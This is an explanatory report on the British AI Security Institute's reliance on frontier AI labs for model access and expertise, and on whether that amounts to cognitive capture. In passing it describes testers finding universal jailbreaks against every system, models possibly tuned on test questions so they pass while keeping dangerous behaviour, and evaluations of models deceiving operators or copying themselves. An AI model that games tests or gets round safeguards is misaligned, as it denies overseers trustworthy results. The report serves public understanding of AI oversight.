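# Government dependence on frontier AI companies for model access and expertise at the AI summits

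## The Taskforce, the Institute and the AI summits

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence models and advises ministers on their risks. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023, the same year Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Its access to the models depends on the few companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the frontier labs, or simply the labs). It has also hired some of its leading staff from the labs.

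Critics say this dependence let the labs shape how the British government understood the risks of AI and, through Britain, the discussions at the summits. They allege cognitive capture, in which officials come to see a problem the way an industry sees it without being bribed or threatened. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who lent what to whom, and on what the government could do if a lab refused a request.

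### What the labs make and what the government tests

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is an ordinary one now. The British government adopted the term for its taskforce and its first summit. "General-purpose" distinguishes these models from software that does one job, such as reading chest X-rays. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes the same distinction. Because a general-purpose model can attempt almost any task in text or code, even its maker has no complete list of its abilities and has to discover them by testing it.

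Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model's output fits the training material well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run, inspect and alter the model without its maker's involvement. Some companies publish their weights. The three labs keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, so outsiders can send questions and read the answers but cannot copy the model. The labs can end this access at any time.

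An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper, named four areas for the first evaluations:

- whether a model helps people who want to commit cybercrime or acquire weapons;
- what it does to society, through bias or manipulation for instance;
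- whether its safeguards and security stand up to attack;
- whether it has abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that could lead to a loss of human control.

By December 2025 the Institute had two years of results to publish. Models had succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber-security tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Institute also measures how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. The Institute's founding paper had warned that evaluations might miss the limits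 of a model's capabilities, and had ruled out certifying any system as "safe".

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the company releases it. These tests could catch a danger before the public is exposed to it, but they are also where a government most needs the company's consent, because only the company has the model before release. Once a model is on sale, a government can use it like any other customer. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) summarises the results of the Institute's April 2024 tests of several publicly available models.

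### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

Until 2023, British policy gave the government little reason to employ people who could run such tests. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a "pro-innovation" strategy under which existing regulators dealt with uses of AI and nobody regulated the underlying technology. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened the worry that this approach would fall short.

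In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak's government founded the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair in June, reporting to both the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. That month Sunak announced that the three labs would give the government access to their models. On 7 September the government renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

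The Frontier AI Taskforce published its first progress report (2023) on the day of the renaming. Hogarth wrote in it that when he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, among roughly 1,500 civil servants. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join in April, so on Hogarth's count the department probably had none in March. Hogarth also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth argued that this had to change, and he began hiring, in part from industry.

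Hogarth's figure covers only one narrow kind of specialist in a single department, and leaves out the intelligence agencies and the universities. He also gave it in a report on how quickly he had closed the gap, where a low starting point makes the progress look greater. But that department housed the Taskforce, and testing a frontier model takes exactly the kind of specialist he was counting. In the summer of 2023 the government could not have checked a lab's claims about its own model without a great deal of outside help.

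### From Taskforce to Institute

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, presented it as a permanent form of the Taskforce, still chaired by Hogarth. The Institute took over the safety research and evaluations, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, while the department remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. The founding paper described the Institute's narrower task as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

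The press release also included warm statements from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their welcome could mean that the labs expected little trouble from the new body, or equally that they shared its concerns. It is weak evidence either way, because a company has little reason to publicly criticise a tester it will have to deal with.

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the Labour government's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said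 the Institute's work would not change. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. That only partly matches the four testing areas set out in 2023, one of which covered bias and other harms to society. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, attributes the shift to Britain aligning itself with new American priorities. If so, at least some of the pressure to narrow the agenda came from the US government, and the labs were not the only influence on it.

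ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and scrapped the department that housed the Institute. The Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* also announced a new AI Taskforce to run the government's overall AI strategy. This is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce.

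### The summits

Bletchley Park turned out to be the first of a series.

| Date | Place and host | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | The Bletchley Declaration, a commitment to identify and study the risks of AI together; an agreement between governments and companies to collaborate on safety testing |
| May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-host | A pledge by 16 companies to identify, assess and manage AI risks |
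| February 2025 | Paris, France | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign |
| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | A declaration of the AI Impact Summit |

These are political documents, and a government or company that ignores one breaks no law. The Institute lists 28 countries as signatories at Bletchley and Rachovitsa lists 29 states, most likely because they differ on whether to count the European Union separately.

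At Bletchley, the Institute also gained a lasting role in the summit series. The countries there agreed to commission a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Institute supplied its secretariat. An interim version appeared the week before the Seoul summit, and the full report followed in 2025. Other governments copied the Institute. Rachovitsa counts seven more such bodies within about two years, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. As host, Britain also had a say over the first summit's agenda. Ideas about AI risk that took hold in the British government in 2023 could therefore reach other governments in several ways, whether they came from civil servants, academics or the labs.

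### What the Institute may and may not do

The Institute may test models, carry out research and give advice, and its advice can reach the top of government. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the end of November 2026, mentions a letter in which the Institute briefed Burnham on growing risks and which he then asked it to publish. But the Institute has no means of forcing a company to hand over a model or of blocking a release. The founding paper said that the Institute "is not a regulator", that it would bear no responsibility for release decisions, and that companies would share information with it voluntarily.

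In January 2025 the government said it would place the Institute on a statutory footing, giving it a basis in an Act of Parliament. The stated aim, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), was to strengthen the Institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. Such a law would make the Institute harder to abolish but would not necessarily give it the power to compel anyone. The government separately promised binding rules for the companies, subject to a consultation.

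Ritchie and colleagues noted that the government had yet to close the gap by July 2025. In November 2026 the Commons committee still listed "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, along with the absence of a power to halt unsafe development. The MPs want a regulator separate from the Institute to hold these powers and the Institute to supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

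In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that might reduce its dependence on AI companies for access to their models. Two opinion writers disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, finds it too weak and describes it as a power to gather information after someone has lost control of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). The Bill had not passed at the end of November, when Burnham was still asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the Institute's help with testing.

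The Institute therefore depends on companies agreeing to give it access to their models, and they may not always do so. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). The following month the AI minister told Parliament that the government had been negotiating with the labs and with Washington "to retain access" to models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that tests of the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, were under way.

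### Marking the homework

In his progress report of September 2023, Hogarth justified having a state tester on the grounds that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". The government repeated the homework line when it launched the Institute. Three years later Narayan made the same case, arguing that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of what they were building.

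Yet the neutral third party could not do its work without the companies. They held the models and, because most testing of the most advanced systems in 2023 took place inside them, much of the expertise. No law obliged them to share either. Such dependence need not bias judgement, since a building inspector who borrows the owner's keys can still write a damning report. But critics ask whether a government that relies on an industry for both models and colleagues ends up focusing on that industry's concerns and missing other problems.

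## What cognitive capture is and how it could be detected

Regulatory capture is the steering of public policy away from the public interest and toward the interest of the industry concerned. Economists and lawyers studied it in railways, airlines and banks long before anyone raised it about AI. Cognitive capture is the kind that needs no bribe or threat, which makes it a plausible danger for a body like the Institute. The lack of bribes or threats also makes captured officials very hard to tell apart from officials who have looked into the matter and think the industry is right.

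### From buying officials to persuading them

The American economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in 1971. He argued that an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. This literature still treats policymakers as being for sale, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) put it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists ways besides bribery that firms can buy influence: an agency may depend on them for its funds, they may support legislators who then pressure the agency, or an official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry.

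Cognitive capture occurs when officials come to share the outlook of the industry they oversee, and so may favour it without realising. In Stigler's account, by contrast, officials favour an industry knowingly, as when one goes easy on an airline in the hope of a job there. Buiter (2008), in *Central banks and financial crises*, applied the term "cognitive capture" to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He argued that its officials had taken on the aims, fears and world view of Wall Street "as if by osmosis", without anyone buying, blackmailing or bribing them. His evidence included the Fed's conduct over the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and its emergency interest-rate cut in January 2008 (passage reproduced in the blog post *Buiter on the central banks*).

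Buiter also compared the Fed, which supervised banks, with the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, which at that time did not, and judged that the Fed had handled the crisis worst. He granted that supervising banks gave the Fed better information about them, but thought it also created a risk of capture. A government institute that works closely with AI labs to test their models gains similar information and takes on a similar risk. However, the three central banks differ in many ways besides supervision, so the comparison is weak evidence. The economist Alan Blinder, Buiter's discussant at the symposium, disagreed with him, and Buiter wrote in his acknowledgements that Blinder's contribution was "quite wrong on the substance".

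Kwak, a law professor, calls the phenomenon cultural capture and tried to explain it with psychology instead of the metaphor of osmosis. He argues that officials more readily adopt a position when it comes from someone they consider part of their own group (identity), look up to (status) or know socially (relationships). One person can fit all three descriptions, as in Kwak's hypothetical example of an agency employee who meets a bank's lawyer. The lawyer went to the same law school as the employee, earns several times as much and sends her children to the same school as the employee's children.

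Experiments support Kwak's claims about identity and status. When researchers sort people into groups on trivial grounds, participants give more money to members of their own group and punish them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, players whom researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, even though the label had almost nothing to do with their answers. Kwak adds that people copy those of high status most when they find it hard to learn for themselves, and a department with one frontier AI researcher is in that position. But none of these experiments involved regulators making policy, and Kwak accepts that such an experiment is unlikely.

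In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different route, which she called information capture. American agencies must consider every submission when they write a rule. In Kwak's summary of her argument, interest groups exploit this by overwhelming the agency with complicated material. In Britain, officials are more likely to see too little information than too much. In both cases, the industry has a large influence on what officials read.

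### How a company's view could become an official's

Together, these accounts describe a chain of events that starts with an imbalance of information. A lab knows how it trained a model, what its own tests found and what it plans to release next. Outsiders know only what the lab has told them or what they can find out by using the model. *Corrupt or Collaborative*, an interview study of financial regulation by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, treats this imbalance as normal. Firms know more than their regulators, so regulators have to deal with firms constantly to do their job.

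Next, somebody selects which information to share. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call this "information management" when a company does it to influence policy. The American and European experts they interviewed cited OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies circulating flattering examples of responsible use. A company also selects information by deciding which model an outsider may test and for how long.

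Someone then has to interpret the results. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 per cent of questions about making pathogens. Whether that is alarming depends on how hard the questions are, what a web search would have found, and what a person without laboratory training could do with the answers. Few people can judge this well, and some of them work at the labs or used to. The psychology Kwak describes matters here because an official who cannot check the reasoning has to decide whom to trust. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

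In the last step, officials stop noticing that what they have heard is an interpretation. For example, people disagree about whether the danger of AI lies mainly in what a model can do or in how an employer or a police force uses it. Officials who have heard the first view often enough from people they respect may come to treat it as a description of the subject. Kwak tells a story about staff of a new consumer protection bureau who visited a large American financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for the bank's regulator.

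Only this last step is cognitive capture. The earlier steps are forms of dependence, which need not change what anyone believes. The process can also stop at any step, for example if a company publishes its weights, an academic repeats a test and gets a different result, or a rival firm has its own reasons to contradict a claim. The information a company selects out of self-interest may also be true.

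### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that observers find capture far too easily. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to get rid of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. The older the Commission grew, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the Commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains a prediction by an interested party and no information about what the Commission did. A lab executive's boast that a minister listens to them would be weak evidence of capture for the same reason.

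They also object to Stigler's method, which was to look at who gained from a regulation and infer its purpose from that. Almost any policy leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners nearly always finds some. Their own standard asks for three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
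- deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Someone who can show only part of this should make a weaker claim than capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that this high standard may miss real cases, but they prefer that error to finding capture where there is none, which they think is far more common. Even their best American candidate, the board that once controlled which companies could enter the airline business, does not clearly meet the standard, because they doubt that anyone has fully shown the industry's part in it.

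They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it. Someone could therefore believe that the labs influenced the Institute's outlook and still think Britain is better off with the Institute.

All three requirements are hard to meet in the British case. Experts do not agree on what the public interest in AI is. Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals for regulation across 17 interviews, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. The four testing areas in the Institute's 2023 founding paper offer a rough standard, but officials wrote that paper after the labs had promised access, and a critic could object that the standard was biased from the start.

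The shift in policy is even harder to detect. Britain had no law on frontier AI for the labs to weaken, so capture would mostly show up as inaction, such as a bill that ministers never introduced or a harm that nobody tested for. It is also unclear which direction of shift would favour the industry. If the labs encouraged ministers to worry about catastrophe, as some critics of Bletchley say, they may have drawn attention away from harms they were already causing, or invited strict rules for themselves. The Institute's decision to drop bias in February 2025 is at least a shift that can be dated, but American pressure may explain it.

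Intent is the biggest obstacle. Carpenter and Moss say there is no capture unless the industry knowingly pushes policy away from the public interest. But a researcher might leave a lab for the civil service out of public spirit and bring along the lab's assumptions about which risks matter. Colleagues could absorb those assumptions without anyone trying to influence them. Under the strict definition this would not be capture, however much it changed policy. In his chapter of the book Carpenter and Moss edited, Kwak concedes that cultural capture does not always meet their definition. He also thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided an outcome.

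Kwak opens his chapter with a court case that shows why. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. That put Citibank, whose card business was in South Dakota, out of reach of California's law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. An official doing the bank a favour would have written this rule, but so would one who sincerely believed that sparing banks fifty different sets of state rules would make credit cheaper for everyone.

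Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of writing the paper was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". When readers asked how he could prove that cultural capture happens, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that this was difficult, since regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than are needed to produce them.

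Cognitive capture is easy to allege and hard to prove because it need not involve a payment or a threat. An accuser can treat officials' agreement with the labs as a symptom, and can dismiss their denials because captured officials would also deny being influenced. If every answer counts as evidence of capture, officials cannot clear themselves and nobody else can find out whether the accusation is right.

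Kwak defends the idea of cognitive capture on practical grounds, arguing that a government that ignores influences it cannot measure will protect itself only against bribery, while sophisticated interest groups keep using whatever works. This is a good argument for precautions, such as hiring people from varied backgrounds or paying someone to argue the other side, but it is not evidence that any particular agency has been captured.

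### What studies of AI policy have found

Two research teams have looked for capture in AI policy, one through interviews and the other through news coverage. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and other researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three were with people at European organisations and one was with an expert at a British think tank. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

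Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The study uses the term for companies stressing some problems over others, or framing problems in ways that suit them. The British expert said companies used workshops and presentations to present certain harms and risks to policymakers as the important ones. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, information management in 9 and cultural capture through status in 7. The flood of paper that Wagner describes came up once. On status, some interviewees said that executives dismissed outside experts as out of date, and that politicians liked to be near a famous technology boss.

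The interviews are good evidence that well-placed people saw the industry shaping the discussion, but much weaker evidence that officials' beliefs had changed. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American policy, and none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak argued bank regulators had with banks. The sample was small and not random, the table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers, and the study was about the United States. The interviewees also mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, whereas the companies Stigler described wanted more regulation, to keep competitors out.

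Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a far harsher verdict. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology and disregarding existing law, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built up in their own discussions. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. For these, their searches returned 24,629 results, which they narrowed to 683 Reuters articles with relevant words in the title. They judged 181 of those suitable and sampled the 75 from them.

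Two members of the team read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common in another 44, and had none in common in the remaining 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and arrived at 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The low initial agreement means that informed readers using the same definitions often identified different mechanisms in the same article, though it does not make the final list wrong.

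The results also depended heavily on how the team chose articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected themselves and in 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. For the "revolving door" between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent, and three of the ten cases were British. The number of mechanisms per article rose from about two around the Bletchley and Seoul summits to about three around the Paris summit. This rise is weak evidence about the summits themselves, because the articles also cover topics such as antitrust, copyright and the EU's AI Act.

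One mechanism on the list, in which governments repeat an industry's framing while ignoring or playing down others, comes close to cognitive capture. A news report can show a minister doing this, but usually not whether the minister got the idea from a company, a civil servant or an election manifesto. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not reveal causes or effects, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond their data.

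The study's count of the arguments that accompany capture is more useful for the British debate. The researchers found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 recurring types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15), followed by appeals to national interest and to competitiveness. None of the 11 is a warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, so the study provides no evidence that the labs won ministers over around the time of Bletchley by talking about catastrophic risk. The labs may not have done so, or the researchers may have been looking for arguments against regulation and so would not have counted an argument for it.

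### Three explanations and what each predicts

Neither team could directly observe what an official was thinking, and later historians with access to the files may not be able to either. An investigator can, however, compare cognitive capture with other explanations for the same behaviour and look for cases where they lead to different predictions.

One alternative to cognitive capture is that officials depend on the labs without their beliefs changing. They have their own opinion of the labs but keep their criticism mild and their requests modest because they need access to the next model. The CFA Institute says that in finance it is hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. Another alternative is that officials and labs have reached the same conclusion from good evidence, some of which did not come from the labs. The table lists what an observer should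 expect to find under each explanation.

| | Cognitive capture | Dependence without changed beliefs | Agreement on independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials think that what the labs offer is enough and seldom ask for more | Officials ask for more, put up with refusals, and look for legal powers or other sources | Officials ask for what a test requires, and reach the same conclusions when they test models without a lab's help |
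| Publication | Reports use the labs' categories and measures even where others exist, and officials see nothing they are leaving out | Published reports are milder than internal ones, and become franker when access is secure | Reports include results that embarrass the labs, with enough detail for others to repeat the work |
| Staffing | Opinions follow careers: people from the labs, and those who work most closely with them, think differently from the rest | Staff of all backgrounds are critical in private and careful in public | Staff from the labs, other staff and outside experts with no ties to the labs come to similar views |
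| Agenda | The labs' favoured topics stay at the top even when contrary evidence arrives | The agenda follows what the labs allow officials to test, and widens when access does | The agenda moves with the evidence, including toward topics the labs would rather avoid |

Government conduct is most informative when the labs' interests and the evidence favour different decisions, because all three explanations predict the same conduct when the two agree. The AI clause that the government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 is therefore fairly informative. A government that wants more power over AI companies probably does not think that what they offer is enough, so the clause fits dependence better than cognitive capture. It is much weaker evidence of what officials believed in 2023, because they may have become frustrated in the three years since.

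The Institute reported that its testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. No lab would choose to advertise that result, so publishing it counts somewhat against capture. It is a weaker clue, though, because a lab that already admits its safeguards are imperfect loses little when the government agrees.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since a minister, a civil servant and a researcher may each deal with the labs on different terms. An official may also soften a report at first as a deliberate tactic to protect access, then after a few years come to think that the softer version was right.

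## What access to the models consisted of

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the chief executives of the three labs at 10 Downing Street. The joint statement from that day, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, but it contains no promise about models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak got each chief executive to agree to let his government test their latest models before release. Officials and the labs then had to set up a way for testers to log in and use the models.

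### "Early or priority access"

Sunak made the deal public on 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He said the labs had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He hoped this would help the government build better evaluations and understand the opportunities and risks.

TIME reports that the government had negotiated this wording with the labs, but not the technical details. "Early" suggests access before release, while "priority" could mean only preferential access to a product already on sale. The "or" meant that a lab could keep its word by giving just one of them. Sunak did not say which models he meant, how long the testers would have, or what they would be able to do. A week later, while a small team in Downing Street was trying to work out what the companies had pledged to share, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to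 OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that this was still unclear.

On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, Hogarth's second progress report for the Frontier AI Taskforce described the pledge as one of "early and deeper access". This is stronger than Sunak's phrase because it drops the "or" and implies more than a customer gets. But Hogarth also wrote that the Taskforce had been working with the companies since June to secure the access, which suggests that they had still not provided at least some of it more than four months after the speech.

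### The request for weights

The Downing Street team considered several arrangements. The labs could hand over the weights, which would let government researchers examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. They could install a model on secure government computers, where officials could safely test its knowledge of nuclear secrets or biological weapons. Or they could let officials connect to a model running on the labs' own computers, which would give away the least but might let lab staff watch the tests.

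The government asked for the weights, and relations became strained. The labs considered the request out of the question. According to TIME, they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government could lead to giving them to many others, including undemocratic ones.

Both arguments suited the labs commercially, since the weights are their most valuable property. The security argument is still serious, because nobody can recall a stolen file. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for a British defence think tank, lists model theft, accidental leaks and stolen log-in details among the risks of giving outside testers access. Google supported the paper and lab staff joined the workshops behind it, so it may lean toward caution, though independent evaluators and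 security specialists also took part. The precedent argument is more about bargaining, because a lab that has turned everyone down can refuse the next government more easily than one that has already said yes to Britain.

The government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that making it had been a mistake. They had realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they were anxious to stay on good terms with the labs.

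A chat interface did not let anyone look inside a model, and it did not solve the problem of classified material. But the government could have done little with the weights in 2023. The Taskforce was helping to set up a supercomputer in Bristol, partly so that researchers could study the inner workings of models, but it did not exist yet in October 2023. TIME reported in January 2025 that the Institute still had neither the infrastructure nor the expertise to study a frontier model's weights. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told the magazine that the Institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

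### No logs and no secrets

Once the government had settled for a connection to the labs' own computers, it had to stop the labs from seeing its tests. Some researchers worried that a company with sight of the tests might adjust its model to pass them while the dangerous behaviour remained. It could do this by training the model on the test questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) also describes this weakness of evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent British research body unconnected to the government's Institute.

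TIME reports that the two sides compromised. The labs agreed to keep no logs of the Institute's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. Anonymity helps because a lab that knew a tester was a biologist could guess what the test was about. The testers agreed not to enter any classified information, and they replaced dangerous subjects with harmless ones. Irving argued that if a model can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus, it can do the same for a dangerous one.

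Asking about harmless substitutes is a reasonable way to measure general laboratory skill, provided that the skill carries over to the dangerous versions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published before it changed its name in February 2025, acknowledges that such substitutes need careful checking with experts in the field. A question about a harmless virus cannot show whether the model has learned a particular secret. It also cannot show whether the safeguards work, since a model might answer it and still refuse the dangerous version.

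The compromise also requires the government to trust the labs. The labs own the servers, so the Institute has no obvious way to confirm from outside that nobody is keeping logs. It also relies on the lab to connect it to the right model. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another with different safety features. A government that held the weights would have had much less reason to worry about logging, but would still have needed to check that its copy matched the released product.

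### What each kind of access reveals

A lab protects a model mainly by training it to refuse certain requests and by surrounding it with separate programs, often called classifiers, that look for dangerous questions and answers. A refusal shows a tester that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have answered. To find that out, the tester needs a "helpful-only" version, one without the trained refusals, and needs the lab to switch off the classifiers. This matters because someone who steals the model or finds a jailbreak may be able to use abilities that the safeguards normally block.

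Testers have deeper access when they can fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model a little more on a narrow set of examples, such as biology questions and answers. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. A lab can offer fine-tuning as a service. The tester sends in the examples, the lab trains the model on its own computers, and the tester queries the altered model without holding its weights.

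The table draws on the access types that Hurel and colleagues list and on the Institute's account of what its tests need. Hurel and colleagues wrote about private evaluators, but a government tester learns the same things from the same access.

| Kind of access | What a tester can learn | What stays hidden | Who controls the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What the model does for a member of the public, and whether particular tricks get past its safeguards | Whether a refusal covers up an ability, and what inside the model produced an answer | The lab, which runs the model, chooses the version and can end the connection |
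| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model can do when nothing stops it, and how much protection each safeguard adds | Abilities that only further training would bring out, and the model's inner workings | The lab, which has to supply a special version or switch the safeguards off |
| Fine-tuning | How much a determined user could improve the model at a dangerous task, and whether a little training undoes its refusals | The model's inner workings, and how the lab trained it originally | The lab, if it offers fine-tuning as a service on its own computers |
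| Weights | All of the above, and what happens inside the model as it answers, without the lab watching | The training data, the lab's own test results and any safeguards outside the model | The tester, within the terms of any contract, once it has a copy |
| Internal documents | How the lab trained and tested the model, and which weaknesses it already knows about | Whatever the lab leaves out, and whether the documents are accurate | The lab, unless a law obliges it to hand them over |

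Evaluators call ordinary query access "black-box" and access to the weights "white-box", and use "grey-box" for arrangements in between. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and Casper (2026) treat access to the model as one of the things a tester needs, along with information about the model and enough time to use both.

The time a lab allows for testing can determine what kind of testing takes place. The AI Security Institute described three tiers. The lightest uses automated questions and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. The middle tier adds manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards, and takes one to two weeks. The heaviest brings in outside experts, and sometimes studies of how much better people do a task with the model's help, and can take several weeks. A lab that allows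 ten days before release effectively rules out the heaviest tier, whatever else it provides. The Institute tried to save time by designing its tests and drafting the format of its reports before it received a model. It also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier version, but did not know how to show that two versions were similar enough.

Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out every risk. He said testers would need far more resources to be more confident that a model lacked a dangerous behaviour and that, with the access the Institute then had, some of the experiments could "only be conducted at the labs".

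Limited access weakens evidence that a model is safe more than evidence that it is dangerous. If a tester with only a chat window gets a model to produce working instructions for a cyber-attack, the finding stands whatever the lab withholds. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have lacked the time, the helpful-only version or the right technique. Charnock and Casper therefore stress that wider access reduces false negatives, meaning dangers that a test misses. The Institute needs the labs' help much more to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one, which is partly why it refuses to certify any model as safe.

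### From a chat window to the safety monitor's reasoning

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had interviewed dozens of people in the field, reported that testers could usually send prompts to a model but could not see its training data. It argued that without this data, testers would find it very hard to tell whether a model had unforeseen abilities.

The government's Institute wanted more as well. In *Early lessons* it published a list of what independent evaluators need:

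- a helpful-only version alongside the version that the lab will release;
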